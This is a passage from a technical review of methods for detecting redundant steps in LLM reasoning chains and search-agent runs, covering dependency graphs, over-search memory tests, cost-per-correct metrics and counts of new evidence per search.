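The neutral steps in AgentProcessBench are closest to the hard cases in RedundancyBench. The best of the 20 models that Fan and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking, matched the human label on 81.6% of all steps. But judges found neutral steps harder to label than correct or incorrect ones, and often labelled neutral steps as correct. Fan and colleagues suggest that the value of a neutral step often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent uses evidence from that step. This would help explain why judges miss redundant steps that look reasonable when the agent takes them.

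Judges may also favour long runs. *BabelJudge* (2026) proposes a test for this bias in which researchers add repeated steps to a good run and ask a judge to choose between the original and the longer version. Since the repeated steps contribute nothing, a judge that picks the longer run is rewarding length. The test would be a useful check on any judge of redundancy, because researchers would know which steps were redundant without asking annotators.

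Researchers already use model-made labels to train smaller detectors. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* trains one to recognize when a reasoning step adds nothing new. A model labels pairs of steps as novel or redundant, and GPT-4o-mini then adds about 560,000 redundant examples by rewriting novel steps to keep the topic but make no progress. *CoTJudger* (2026) instead has a model turn a chain into a graph, and *CRISP* (2026) trains a model to label an agent's steps from last to first. A detector trained on such labels can be fast and consistent, but it will also learn the labelling model's mistakes, and testing it only on labels from the same model would not reveal them.

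## Mapping which steps depend on which

Whether a run needed a step depends on what later steps did with it, so some researchers turn the whole run into a graph. Each step is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second step uses the result of the first. The researchers merge steps that repeat each other, find the shortest path or smallest part of the graph that still leads from the question to the answer, and count the rest as redundant.

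In the Hawaii trajectory, the question leads to step 1, which supplies Lingle's name. Step 2 returned the same passage, so it merges with step 1. Arrows run from the merged node to step 3 (her party), step 4 (her climate bills) and step 5 (her successor's party). The answer, "Republican", comes from step 3, so an arrow runs from there to step 6. Nothing uses the result of step 5, so it is a dead end. Step 4 supports a condition in the question but does not supply the answer, so it is not on the shortest path either. That path is steps 1, 3 and 6, half the run. The truncation test also gave a ratio of 0.5, but it kept steps 1, 2 and 3.

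A shortest path can leave out something essential when a step uses more than one earlier result. Step 4 takes Lingle's name from step 1 and the climate bills from the question. If the final review mentions the bills, another arrow runs from step 4 to step 6. The shortest route from question to answer then goes through step 4 alone and leaves out the party. Steps that use more than one earlier result are common. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped 1,260 chains from five models and found an average of 1.3 to 2.0 incoming links per step, depending on the model and task.

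One remedy is to work backwards from the answer and keep whatever each necessary step used. *WebClipper* (2026), a method for pruning the runs of web agents, finds the shortest path from question to answer, then works backwards to add other actions that contributed. It repeats the whole process three times for each run to make the result more robust.

Search agents leave better evidence of these links than pure reasoning chains do, because the words of a query often come from an earlier result. *SearchAtlas* (2026) traces each part of a new query to an earlier source and removes redundant links. It also compares the evidence with the conditions in the question, so a check such as step 4 could count as useful. *ParallelMuse* (2025) instead measures the share of discovered entities that contributed to the answer. The duplicate search at step 2 would not change that share, because it discovered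 nothing new.

### Shortest paths in 21 models

In a pure reasoning chain there are no queries to trace, so researchers usually have a model infer the links from the text. In *CoTJudger*, published in March 2026, GPT-5 divides a chain into single reasoning actions, labels what each one does and finds any correct answers. Software links each step to the next and then adds shortcuts past

- a check that confirms an earlier step;
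- a mistake that a later step corrects; and
- an approach that the model abandons for another.

Steps that repeat each other share a node. The software lists the paths to each correct answer from shortest to longest, and GPT-5 accepts the first one whose steps are enough to derive the answer. If a chain has N steps and this path has L, the share of steps off the path is

R = (N − L)/N

Unlike the redundancy ratio from truncation, this share can include steps from anywhere in the chain. But the default links record only the order of the steps, not which earlier results each step used, so a needless calculation usually stays on the path unless GPT-5 labels it as a repetition, a check or another kind of step that the software can bypass.

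The researchers tested 21 models on 896 questions in mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning. The table gives six of them.

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens | Steps | Steps on shortest path | Share off the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.3% | 4,160 | 10.7 | 7.0 | 33.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.4% | 1,080 | 21.5 | 9.1 | 33.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.5% | 451 | 21.8 | 11.9 | 36.8% |
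| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.2% | 1,794 | 45.9 | 10.3 | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.8% | 4,313 | 149.8 | 12.4 | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 85.3% | 6,955 | 181.2 | 46.8 | 86.5% |

The last column averages the shares of individual chains, so it differs from a share calculated from the average step counts. For every model except Qwen3-Max, the shortest path averaged 7 to 13 steps, although the full chains averaged 11 to 303. Steps off the path were rare at the start of a chain and most common near the end, where models often check and summarize their work.

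Gemini 3 Pro's low share may be misleading. It used about 390 tokens per step, compared with 29 for DeepSeek-R1, probably because the researchers received only a summary of Gemini's reasoning. If so, the share describes only the summary. The result for gpt-oss-120b is more informative because that model is open and its full chain is available.

To validate the method, the researchers ran it three times on 2,688 chains from three models. The step counts, labels and detected answers were 92% to 96% consistent between runs, but this doesn't show that GPT-5's outputs were correct. In a second test, GPT-5 rewrote each shortest path as fluent text without the final answer. The original model then used this text to answer the question again, and gave the same answer as before 95.1% of the time. This result is encouraging, but the test, like the truncation test by Zhai and colleagues, lacks a control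 in which the model answers without any reasoning. The researchers had also used the same chains to develop the method.

### Separating repetition from inefficient paths

*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) used graphs to divide redundancy into two kinds. The chains of thought came from three open models, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, answering GPQA's science questions. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, labeled every pair of steps by whether the later one drew on the earlier one, commented on it or repeated it.

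Suppose a chain has N steps, M remain after merging repetitions, and the most efficient path has P. The total loss is

(N − M)/N + (M − P)/N

The first term measures repetition and checking, and the second measures inefficient paths. If merging reduces a chain from 50 steps to 45 and its path has 20 steps, the first term is 10% and the second is 50%.

| GPQA chains | Repetition and checking | Inefficient paths |
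|---|---|---|
| Shortest third | 0.0% | 25.1% |
| Middle third | 1.5% | 48.7% |
| Longest third | 19.2% | 72.6% |
| All | 6.6% | 49.0% |

Loops, in which a chain returns to something it has already covered, began to appear at 35 to 45 steps and then took up a growing share of the chain. Banfi and colleagues see these loops as useful checking and exploration but did not test whether the loops improved the answers.

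The starting point of 35 to 45 steps may partly reflect the method. A chain of 10 steps has 45 pairs of steps to compare, a chain of 40 has 780 and a chain of 100 has 4,950. If Llama wrongly marked one pair in a thousand as a repetition, false loops would be rare in short chains and common in long ones. The figure also depends on the rule for dividing chains into steps, which splits the text at words such as "However" and "Therefore" and merges fragments under 100 characters into the next step.

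The 49.0% figure has a more serious problem. Before looking for a path, the algorithm deletes every step that a model judge, GPT-5 Mini, labelled redundant or irrelevant. It then visits all the remaining steps, so P is the number of steps the judge kept. Reordering the steps would not change P, yet Banfi and colleagues attribute part of the loss to inefficient ordering. The judge's instructions define a redundant step as one that repeats earlier information, and fewer than 1% of steps were irrelevant. The 49.0% must therefore also consist mostly of repetition, as GPT-5 Mini judged it. The difference between 6.6% and 49.0% may reflect how the two models recognize repetition more than it reflects checking and inefficiency.

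Some of the shares are also implausibly high. In the longest third of chains from one 7-billion-parameter model, the two losses add up to 98.9%. That would leave about two steps in a chain of 200, which is probably too few to answer a graduate-level science question.

The paper validates the links more thoroughly than the judge's labels. Two people and a Claude model independently classified 95 pairs of steps from three chains, and Llama matched their majority label on 85.3% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.82. But the majority found only two repetitions, so this sample barely tests the merging behind the 6.6%. The paper reports no human check of the redundancy labels behind the 49.0%. In another test, a classifier given only the graph correctly identified about two thirds of the steps that GPT-5 Mini had labelled redundant, and a similar share of the relevant ones. The graph therefore contained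 some information about redundancy, but not enough to detect it reliably.

### Removing reviews that lead nowhere

Graphs are especially useful for finding unnecessary reviews, because they show whether any later step used the result. Yuan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs*, published in April, had a model build a graph of each chain and label every node as progress or review. They removed a review if

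- fewer than two later nodes depended on it, directly or indirectly; or
- it came in the last tenth of the graph, measured by distance from the start.

The first rule removes checks that few or no later steps depend on, and the second removes checks that come after the model has probably found the answer. The first rule would remove the check on Lingle's climate bills, because at most the final step depends on it. In general, this rule tends to remove checks that find nothing wrong, even when they were worth making, because they often lead to no further work, whereas finding an error usually leads to a correction and more steps.

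Yuan and colleagues pruned 3,335 chains for about $20, reducing the average number of reviews from 16.8 to 4.5 and the average length from 6,468 tokens to 4,439. They then gave 1,000 of the chains to a 7-billion-parameter model and asked it for the answers. It answered 98.95% of questions correctly with the full chains, 93.70% with the pruned ones and 73.60% with chains cut to the same length as the pruned ones. Pruning preserved accuracy much better than simple cutting, but the five-point loss suggests that some of the deleted reviews mattered.

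In training, the model first learned to imitate the pruned chains. It then learned to prefer correct solutions with fewer reviews and tokens over other correct solutions. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and penalized those much longer than the shortest correct attempt at the same problem.

| Average over five mathematics benchmarks | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model, before | 8,134 | 59.7% |
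| 7-billion-parameter model, after | 4,660 | 61.0% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter model, before | 7,442 | 46.7% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter model, after | 4,762 | 49.9% |

The larger model's reasoning became 43% shorter and the smaller model's 36% shorter. Average accuracy rose for both, although the smaller model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 30.8% to 26.7%.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the graphs. An existing method that uses no graphs, only reinforcement learning that rewards short, correct solutions, reduced the larger model's average to 5,515 tokens with 59.4% accuracy. That is about three quarters of the reduction Yuan and colleagues achieved. They measured the effect of adding each training stage but did not isolate the effect of pruning by repeating all three stages with unpruned chains.

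People also checked 100 of the graph's nodes. The model's labels had an F1 score of 0.93 for reviews and 0.87 for progress, and 85% of the nodes contained a single reasoning step. These scores support the labels, but the paper reports no similar check of the links, which both pruning rules depend on.

### Graphs of proposed answers

*Towards Structural Understanding of LLM Overthinking* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, Google DeepMind, July 2026) introduces TRACE, an analyser that builds a different kind of graph, in which the nodes are answers instead of steps. TRACE uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to break a chain into sub-thoughts, each of which must make sense on its own, complete a line of reasoning and propose an answer. Gemini also labels how each sub-thought relates to earlier ones, for example as a verification, a correction or a return to an earlier path. If the model being analysed checks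 the same answer again, the graph has a loop from that answer to itself. TRACE then combines the graphs for similar questions and drops the less frequent answers and links.

Models showed two patterns when they considered at least three different answers. In the Explorer pattern, the correct answer could appear at any stage, and the model often kept trying alternatives after finding it. Qwen3-235B, the largest model in the study, followed this pattern. In the Late Landing pattern, early answers were usually wrong and the last was usually right, but the model then checked it repeatedly. Qwen3-32B and two other models followed this pattern. Zhang and colleagues conclude that overthinking comes mainly from too much exploration and verification.

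The study defines overthinking as continuing to reason after the benefit of another sub-thought falls below a chosen threshold. An earlier version, *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, tested this on questions such as what date comes 3,674 days after 26 February 1068. The researchers stopped each model after different numbers of sub-thoughts and made it answer. They also tried a rule that stops the model after two consecutive checks of the same answer, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

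| Model | Accuracy, full reasoning | After eight sub-thoughts | After two checks in a row | Average length, full reasoning | Average length, two checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (Explorer) | 52.9% | 63.3% | 62.2% | 2,722 words | 1,315 words |
| Qwen3-32B (Late Landing) | 83.8% | 84.8% | 68.9% | 4,000 words | 1,874 words |

The same rule made the Explorer more accurate but lowered the Late Landing model's accuracy by about 15 percentage points. When the researchers required three checks from Qwen3-32B, its accuracy recovered to 80.2%, with an average length of 2,463 words. How reliably a repeated check indicates a settled answer therefore depends on the model.

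These experiments give some practical support for the patterns, but they cover only one type of question. The researchers also chose a different threshold for each model after seeing the results, and both thresholds put the stopping point at eight sub-thoughts. The main text of the 2025 version reports no comparison between Gemini's labels and human ones. TRACE is also less suited to finding waste before the first proposed answer, because every sub-thought has to contain an answer.

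### Stated links and real influence

People can identify the links in a chain consistently when they start from the same list of steps. For *ReasoningFlow*, four of the researchers labelled 31 chains, with two working independently on each. Their chance-corrected agreement on which steps were linked, and how, was 0.92 out of 1. Models were less reliable. The best model that Lee and colleagues tested had an F1 score of 0.646 for finding and classifying links, measured against these human labels. A necessary step can look like a dead end when a model misses a link, and inventing links can make redundant steps look necessary.

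One study found that 79.6% of the mistakes in reasoning models' chains had no connection to the final answer, while 14.4% led to a wrong answer and 6.0% led to a correct one. This suggests that models abandon many of their mistakes, but the mapping may have missed some connections to the answer.

Even a correctly identified link reflects only how the written reasoning uses a step, which may differ from the step's effect on the answer. If the agent in the Hawaii run could have identified Lingle as a Republican without searching, the graph would still have an arrow from step 3 to the answer, although the search changed nothing. A check might also stop a model from abandoning a correct answer, but the graph would not show this if no later step mentioned the check. Deletion tests measure such effects more directly, although leaked or recovered information can distort their results.

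Lee and colleagues compared the links in the text with a causal measure. They hid an earlier step from the model's attention and measured how much this changed the model's word probabilities in a later step. For QwQ-32B on AIME problems, this measure predicted the links in the text little better than a rule that connected each step to the nearest earlier ones. This result is evidence against treating the graphs as maps of how a model computes its answer. But the weak match may also be due to the causal measure, because distance between steps adds noise to it.

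The results also depend on what counts as a step. If step 6 of the Hawaii run becomes two nodes, one for the review and one for the answer, the shortest path still has three nodes but the run now has seven. The share of nodes off the path rises from 50% to 57%, although the agent did the same thing.

A shortest path can be found only after the run ends, and it can include only steps the agent took. Suppose an agent begins with Hawaii's first governor and searches for each successor in turn until it reaches Lingle. Every search depends on the one before, so all of them are on the path and none count as redundant, even though a single search could have found her. A standard based on the question avoids this problem. When He and colleagues compared visual search benchmarks, they had a model draft the minimum chain of evidence for questions without existing step labels. Human annotators then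 inspected every draft, removed redundant steps and added missing links. Such chains can be used to identify a roundabout route, but they require human work on each question and may not cover every valid way to reach the answer.

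## Searches for facts the model already knows

Even a search that supplies the answer can be unnecessary if the model already knew the fact. Researchers call this over-search. To detect it, they withhold the search result and check whether the model still gives the same answer.

### The memory test

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, ran this test on every search in an agent's trajectory. For each search, they

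1. keep everything the agent had read and written up to that point;
2. add a sentence in which the model undertakes to answer the query from its own knowledge;
3. let the model answer without searching; and
4. have a model judge compare this answer with the one the agent reached after searching.

If the two answers match, the search counts as over-search. The test withholds only the current result, so the model can still use what it found in earlier searches. The table shows the likely verdicts on the five searches in the Hawaii trajectory for two hypothetical models.

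| Search | Model that knows all the facts | Model that knows none of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The 6th governor | Over-search | Needed |
| 2. The same search, reworded | Over-search | Over-search, because step 1 already gave the name |
| 3. Lingle's party | Over-search | Needed |
| 4. Lingle's climate bills | Over-search | Over-search, if the model repeats the claim in the question |
| 5. Abercrombie's party | Over-search | Needed |

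The two verdicts on step 3 differ, so this kind of redundancy depends on the model as well as the step. The verdict can also change as a single model trains. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the share of questions a model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% to 24.3% between training steps 100 and 300.

The memory test checks whether the agent needed a search to answer its sub-question, but not whether it needed to ask that sub-question. The verdict on step 5 shows this limit, since a model that does not know Abercrombie's party has to search for it, even though the original question was not about Abercrombie.

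### Over-search and under-search rates

Skipping a search is useful only if the agent's memory is right. The opposite error, under-search, occurs when an agent relies on memory and gets a fact wrong. To measure it, Wu and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4o the sub-question from each step in which the agent had not searched, and counted the step as under-search if the two models' answers differed.

They tested two agents, R1-Searcher and Search-R1, both built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The questions came from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. Bamboogle is a small, hand-written set of questions that combine several facts.

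| | R1-Searcher | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Over-search, share of searches | 20.2% | 27.7% |
| Under-search, share of steps without a search | 63% | 34% |
| MuSiQue questions with more searches than hops | 10.6% | 51.2% |
| Bamboogle questions with more searches than hops | 6.4% | 40.8% |

R1-Searcher looks more efficient when judged on over-search alone, but its answers from memory were wrong almost twice as often. A detector has to report both rates because an agent can improve either one at the expense of the other. It can eliminate over-search by never searching, or under-search by searching at every step. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed this trade-off in *HiPRAG*, a method that builds a memory test into training. When they rewarded a 3-billion-parameter agent only for avoiding over-search, its under-search rate rose from 47.5% to 52.7%.

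*Search Wisely* describes over-searches as searches for facts the agents could have given correctly from memory. But its test checks only whether an agent gives the same answer with and without the search, so a search also counts as over-search if the agent gives the same wrong answer both times. The test is reasonable for finding searches that didn't change the answer, but some of the searches in the 20.2% and 27.7% may have been for facts the agents didn't know.

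The under-search figures probably include reasoning errors that a search would not have prevented, such as retrieving two dates and then misjudging which is earlier. *MetaRAG* (2026), another training method for search agents, uses a stricter definition of under-search that excludes mistakes made when the available evidence already supports the correct answer. Searching can also introduce errors. In *NoteVQA* (2026), a benchmark of image-based questions from online communities, giving a large Qwen3.5 model access to search corrected 33 of its 252 answers and made 28 correct ones wrong.

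Comparing the number of searches with the number of hops in a question gives weaker evidence of waste than the memory test. On MuSiQue, Search-R1 used more searches than hops on 51.2% of questions, but it answered only about a sixth of those correctly (8.8% of all questions). In the runs that failed, the agent may have had good reason to keep looking.

Small changes to the memory test can greatly change the over-search rate. The *HiPRAG* paper calls the earlier version brittle because the added sentence can conflict with the reasoning before it. *HiPRAG* instead asks the model the query as a standalone question. With this version, agents trained without the paper's special reward had over-search rates of only 3.8% to 8.4%. This version also makes a duplicate such as step 2 harder to catch, because the model can no longer see the result of step 1.

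The *HiPRAG* abstract reports that over-search fell from more than 27% to 2.3%, but the 27% comes from the earlier test. On the new test, the same kind of 7-billion-parameter agent had an over-search rate of 5.2% without the special reward. Tang and colleagues later measured a rate of 19.5% for a 7-billion-parameter HiPRAG agent, using a test modelled on HiPRAG's own. Over-search rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the tests and judges are the same.

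### Rewarding confident searches

Wu and colleagues argue that agents search badly because they are unsure what they know. To test this, they sampled five responses per question from each of four 3-billion-parameter agents and grouped the responses by how confident the agent was in its search queries. The more confident group was more accurate in ten of the 16 combinations of agent and benchmark, and equally accurate in the other six.

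They then built confidence into the reward for training. Let c be the lowest probability that the model gave to any token in its search queries. The reward is

R = 1 if the answer is correct and c is at least 0.4, and R = 0 otherwise

If a model gives the tokens of its only query probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.35, then c is 0.35 and the run earns no reward, even if its answer is correct. A run without searches earns the reward if its answer is correct. This reward did not teach a new agent to search effectively, so the researchers applied it to a 3-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 that could already do so. For comparison, they also trained the same agent further, for the same amount, with a reward for correct answers alone.

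| | Reward for correct answers | Reward with confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match accuracy, seven benchmarks | 30.9% | 34.4% |
| Over-search | 21.10% | 19.89% |
| Under-search | 42.04% | 34.71% |

Under-search fell by 7.3 percentage points but over-search by only 1.2, probably because c measures how confident the model is in the wording of a query rather than whether it knows the answer. A model can be confident in the query "Linda Lingle party" whether or not it already knows her party.

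The paper's example also suggests the confidence reward can encourage avoidable searches. Asked which country Sul America Esporte Clube is in, the agent with the ordinary reward reasoned that the club was probably Brazilian but never gave a definite answer. The agent with the confidence reward searched, with a confidence of 0.99, and answered "Brazil". The search may have helped it commit to an answer, but the memory test would count it as over-search if the agent could have answered from memory.

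### Measuring the gain from more searches

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, measure over-search across a set of questions instead of step by step. They argue that single runs are unreliable because a model can be right for the wrong reasons or switch between right and wrong answers as it searches. They define A(q, S) as 1 if the model responds correctly to question q after the searches S, and 0 otherwise. Declining to answer counts as correct when the question has no answer. Over-search begins when the average of A stops or nearly stops rising while searching continues to use more resources.

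Their main measure is tokens per correctness (TPC), the total cost divided by the number of correct responses:

TPC = Σ(g + 0.25x + 500s) / number of correct responses

For each question, g is the number of tokens the model generates, x is the number it reads, and s is the number of searches. The following invented example uses ten questions.

| Searches per question | Tokens generated | Tokens read | Cost per question | Correct | TPC |
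|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 400 | 300 | 6 | 500 |
| 1 | 250 | 1,400 | 1,100 | 8 | 1,375 |
| 2 | 300 | 2,800 | 2,000 | 8 | 2,500 |

The first round of searches uses 8,000 extra tokens and adds two correct answers, or 4,000 tokens per added answer. The second round uses 9,000 extra tokens and adds no correct answers. TPC rises both times, so a rise alone does not show that the searches were useless, and one also has to check how many correct answers they added.

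The weight of 500 per search also appears to be miscalculated. Xie and colleagues base it on prices of $0.60 per million output tokens and $5 per thousand searches. At those prices, a search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens, so TPC greatly understates the cost of searching.

One experiment raised the limit on search rounds for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, from 0 to 19. The model's overall accuracy was 57.4% without searching, 60.9% with a limit of three rounds and 60.1% with a limit of 19. TPC almost doubled between the last two limits, from 4,661 to 9,120. This is clearer evidence of over-search than the rise in TPC alone, because accuracy did not improve.

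The researchers also applied a truncation test to searches. For each correct response, they removed searches from the end to find the smallest number that still gave a correct response. Six models averaged 0.620 searches per question when 0.364 would have been enough. The paper reports this excess as 70.5% of the searches needed, which is about 41% of all searches. Like the redundancy ratio for reasoning chains, this measure covers only successful runs and counts a lucky early guess as a sufficient stopping point.

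### Questions that no search can answer

A model may also know that a question has no answer, in which case searching for one is at best a waste. To study this, Xie and colleagues built OverSearchQA, a benchmark of 594 answerable and 594 unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones ask about something unknown ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out necessary context ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). The researchers matched the two sets by length and subject so that models could not easily tell them apart by style.

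The table gives averages for nine models without and with search.

| Category | Answerable questions, answered correctly | Unanswerable questions, declined |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 40.7% → 60.2% | 65.0% → 60.4% |
| False premise | 50.8% → 65.3% | 69.6% → 60.7% |
| Missing context | 73.8% → 80.6% | 27.7% → 22.0% |
| Overall | 55.5% → 68.8% | 54.7% → 47.7% |

With search, the models improved at answering by 13.3 percentage points and got worse at declining to answer by 7.0 points. The paper reports these as relative changes, a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss. Average TPC doubled from 382 to 765.

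For most models, the loss is also much smaller than the average. Hermes3-3B, a small model, went from declining 60.8% of unanswerable questions to 27.5%. The other eight fell from an average of 52.7% to 50.2%, and Kimi-K2 improved slightly. So the evidence that search helps with answerable questions is stronger than the evidence that it generally stops models from declining unanswerable ones.

In individual cases, search results clearly misled the models. Without search, Kimi-K2 explained that Atlantis has no verified location. After one search, it gave the coordinates of a rock formation in Mauritania. The models declined to answer unanswerable questions 16% to 20% of the time when everything they retrieved seemed to support an answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when all of it suggested that the question had no answer. Only 13% to 22% of the documents they retrieved for these questions suggested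 that there was no answer.

#### Noisy search results

The researchers replaced a current copy of Wikipedia with C5, a noisier collection of general web pages with Wikipedia removed. Average TPC for six models rose from 733 to 2,607, while accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%. They interpret this as noisy retrieval making over-search worse. But the same models averaged about 60% without search, so searching the noisy collection still helped considerably. Much of the increase in TPC may have come from searches the models needed because good evidence was harder to find.

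#### Attempts to reduce over-search

The researchers tried three changes to the models' instructions and one to the document library.

| Method | Answerable, correct | Unanswerable, declined | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Warning that some questions have no answer | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Warning with examples | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Judging first whether the question has an answer | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
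| Adding documents that explain why the answer is unavailable | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

With the new instructions, models declined 10 to 13 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions, while their scores on the answerable ones fell by less than two points. Part of the fall in TPC comes from these additional correct responses rather than from less searching. None of the methods checks whether the model already knows the answer, so they do little to prevent searches such as step 3 of the Hawaii run.

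### Guesses, changing facts and sources

As with truncation, a lucky guess can pass the memory test. A model with no memory of Lingle has about an even chance of answering "Republican". *Search Wisely* and *HiPRAG* each compare a single answer from memory with the answer obtained by searching, so they cannot distinguish this guess from knowledge. Xie and colleagues average over many questions. This makes the overall result more stable, but lucky guesses still count as correct.

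Tang and colleagues sample four answers without search and treat the question as one the model can answer from memory if at least two are correct. This test works well against unlikely guesses. A guess with a 10% chance of being right passes about 5% of the time, compared with 10% if only one answer were sampled. But a guess between two equally likely answers passes 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a single answer. Requiring all four answers to be correct would reduce this to 6%, but a model that is right 90% of the time would then fail about a third of the time.

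Repeated sampling can also reveal false beliefs that a single answer might not reveal. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) samples up to five answers from memory and tests whether searching corrects the first wrong one. But a model can repeat the same mistake every time, so consistent answers don't prove that it knows the fact.

A model's memory also cannot show whether a fact has changed since training. Lingle will always be the 6th governor of Hawaii, but a remembered answer about the current governor may be out of date. Xie and colleagues removed questions from their benchmark if the answers had changed, such as one about the death of a television character who was still alive when the question was written. This makes the benchmark more reliable, but removes some of the cases in which a search is most useful.

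*Search Wisely*, *HiPRAG* and *SAAS* all trained agents with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which creates the opposite risk. An agent searching that copy for the governor of Hawaii would find David Ige, who left office in 2022, while the model might remember his successor, Josh Green. Because the two answers differ, the memory test would count the search as necessary, even though it replaced a current fact with an outdated one.

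Even when the model's memory is correct and current, the user may want a source. *RAVine* (2025), an evaluation framework for search agents, notes that an agent cannot support a fact from memory with a citation, which makes the answer harder to verify. The memory tests in *Search Wisely*, *HiPRAG* and *SAAS* compare only the answers, so they give no credit for a source. Xie and colleagues do not credit sources either, but they acknowledge that the right amount of searching depends on the use, and that medicine and law justify more than casual conversation does. An agent that learns to minimize over-search by these measures could therefore give more answers that are correct but that users cannot check.

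## Searches that return no new evidence

A search for a fact the agent does not know can still be wasted, because it may return only irrelevant documents or ones the agent has already found. Researchers can measure this without rerunning the agent by counting the new relevant documents each search returned. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, used this count to compare six search agents.

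### Counting new documents

Liu and Zhu divide a run into episodes. An episode starts with a search and includes any pages the agent opens before its next search. Let Cₖ be the set of relevant documents found by the end of episode k. The new evidence from that episode is

Δₖ = Cₖ \ Cₖ₋₁

which means the documents in Cₖ that were not already in Cₖ₋₁. An episode is

- productive if it adds at least one new relevant document;
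- redundant if it returns relevant documents, but only ones found earlier; and
- unproductive if it returns no relevant documents.

Suppose annotators marked three documents as relevant to the Hawaii question. Document A names Lingle as the 6th governor, B gives her party, and C describes her climate bills.

| Search | Relevant documents returned | New | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The 6th governor | A | A | Productive |
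| 2. The same search, reworded | A | None | Redundant |
| 3. Lingle's party | B | B | Productive |
| 4. Lingle's climate bills | C | C | Productive |
| 5. Abercrombie's party | None | None | Unproductive |

Step 6 has no search, so it is not an episode. The count detects the duplicate at step 2 because it compares results instead of queries. It also counts the check on the climate bills as productive, while truncation marks it as redundant. Step 3 is productive even if the model had already memorized Lingle's party, because memorized facts don't affect the count. The count does not depend on the agent's answer, so it also works on failed runs.

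Liu and Zhu's results depend on relevance labels taken from *BrowseComp-Plus*. To create these labels, OpenAI's o3 model received each question together with its answer and searched for web pages that supported each clue. Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages, marking the supporting passages and looking for other pages where o3's were inadequate. In cross-checks of a sample, annotators agreed more than 80% of the time on average. The 830 questions have an average of 6.1 relevant documents each, of which 2.9 are gold evidence. Liu and Zhu use all the relevant documents to label episodes and only the gold evidence to judge whether an agent had found what it needed to answer.

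### Most searches found nothing new

All six agents have downloadable weights. Each attempted every question using the same search model, which returned five shortened documents per query. The agents could also open a document in full.

| Agent | Accuracy | Median searches | Gold evidence found | Runs with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 33 | 52.0% | 12.8% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 30 | 64.2% | 38.0% |
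| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 19 | 63.0% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 21 | 75.4% | 0.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 22 | 78.2% | 16.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 14 | 78.7% | 9.8% |

Depending on the agent, 6% to 23% of episodes were productive, 20% to 29% were redundant, and 50% to 70% were unproductive. The median run had two or three productive episodes. On 8% to 24% of questions, the agent had none.

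Agents seldom issued the same query twice in a row. Liu and Zhu called a query a repeat if its word overlap with the previous query was at least 0.85, where 1 means identical words. Repeats made up 5.0% of gpt-oss-120b's queries and at most 1.5% of the other agents'. Most redundant episodes must therefore have come from reworded queries or from a return to an older one. Search systems make this more likely because they usually handle each query separately and keep no record of what the agent has seen. *ITER* (2026), which proposes a search system that keeps such a record, found that 54.9% of the documents agents opened came up again in a later search. Wording still affects how many results recur, however. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) examined more than 14 million real requests and found that repeated queries kept about 78% of the previous results, while exploratory queries kept about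 7%.

In the median run, the last episode to return new evidence was between the 3rd and the 9th, depending on the agent. The median number of episodes after it varied much more, from 1 for GLM 5.1 to 19 for gpt-oss-120b. Runs with wrong answers were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as those with correct answers, although their last new evidence came only 0.6 to 6.7 episodes later. Most of the extra length came from searches that returned no new evidence.

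*When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (Soudani, Lingg and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in seven agents on three sets of questions. The agents found most of their gold evidence in the first few steps. Soudani and colleagues also recorded whether irrelevant documents were new or already seen, and found that agents retrieved fewer new documents of every kind as they went on. This is useful because Liu and Zhu's unproductive label covers both an agent that explores new ground without success and one that keeps getting the same irrelevant pages.

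After an agent found its first gold document, 58% to 74% of its later episodes added no relevant document. Across all episodes, including those from long runs that never found any gold evidence, the share was higher, at 77.5% to 93.6%. Still, 26% to 42% of the episodes after the first gold document added a relevant document, so an agent that stopped there would often miss further evidence.

Search results made up 66% to 85% of the text in the agents' contexts, compared with 2% to 16% for documents they had opened in full. Old results add to the cost of every later turn and can fill the context completely. Tongyi DeepResearch gave no answer in 38% of its runs, mainly because its context filled up.

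### Finding evidence and searching longer

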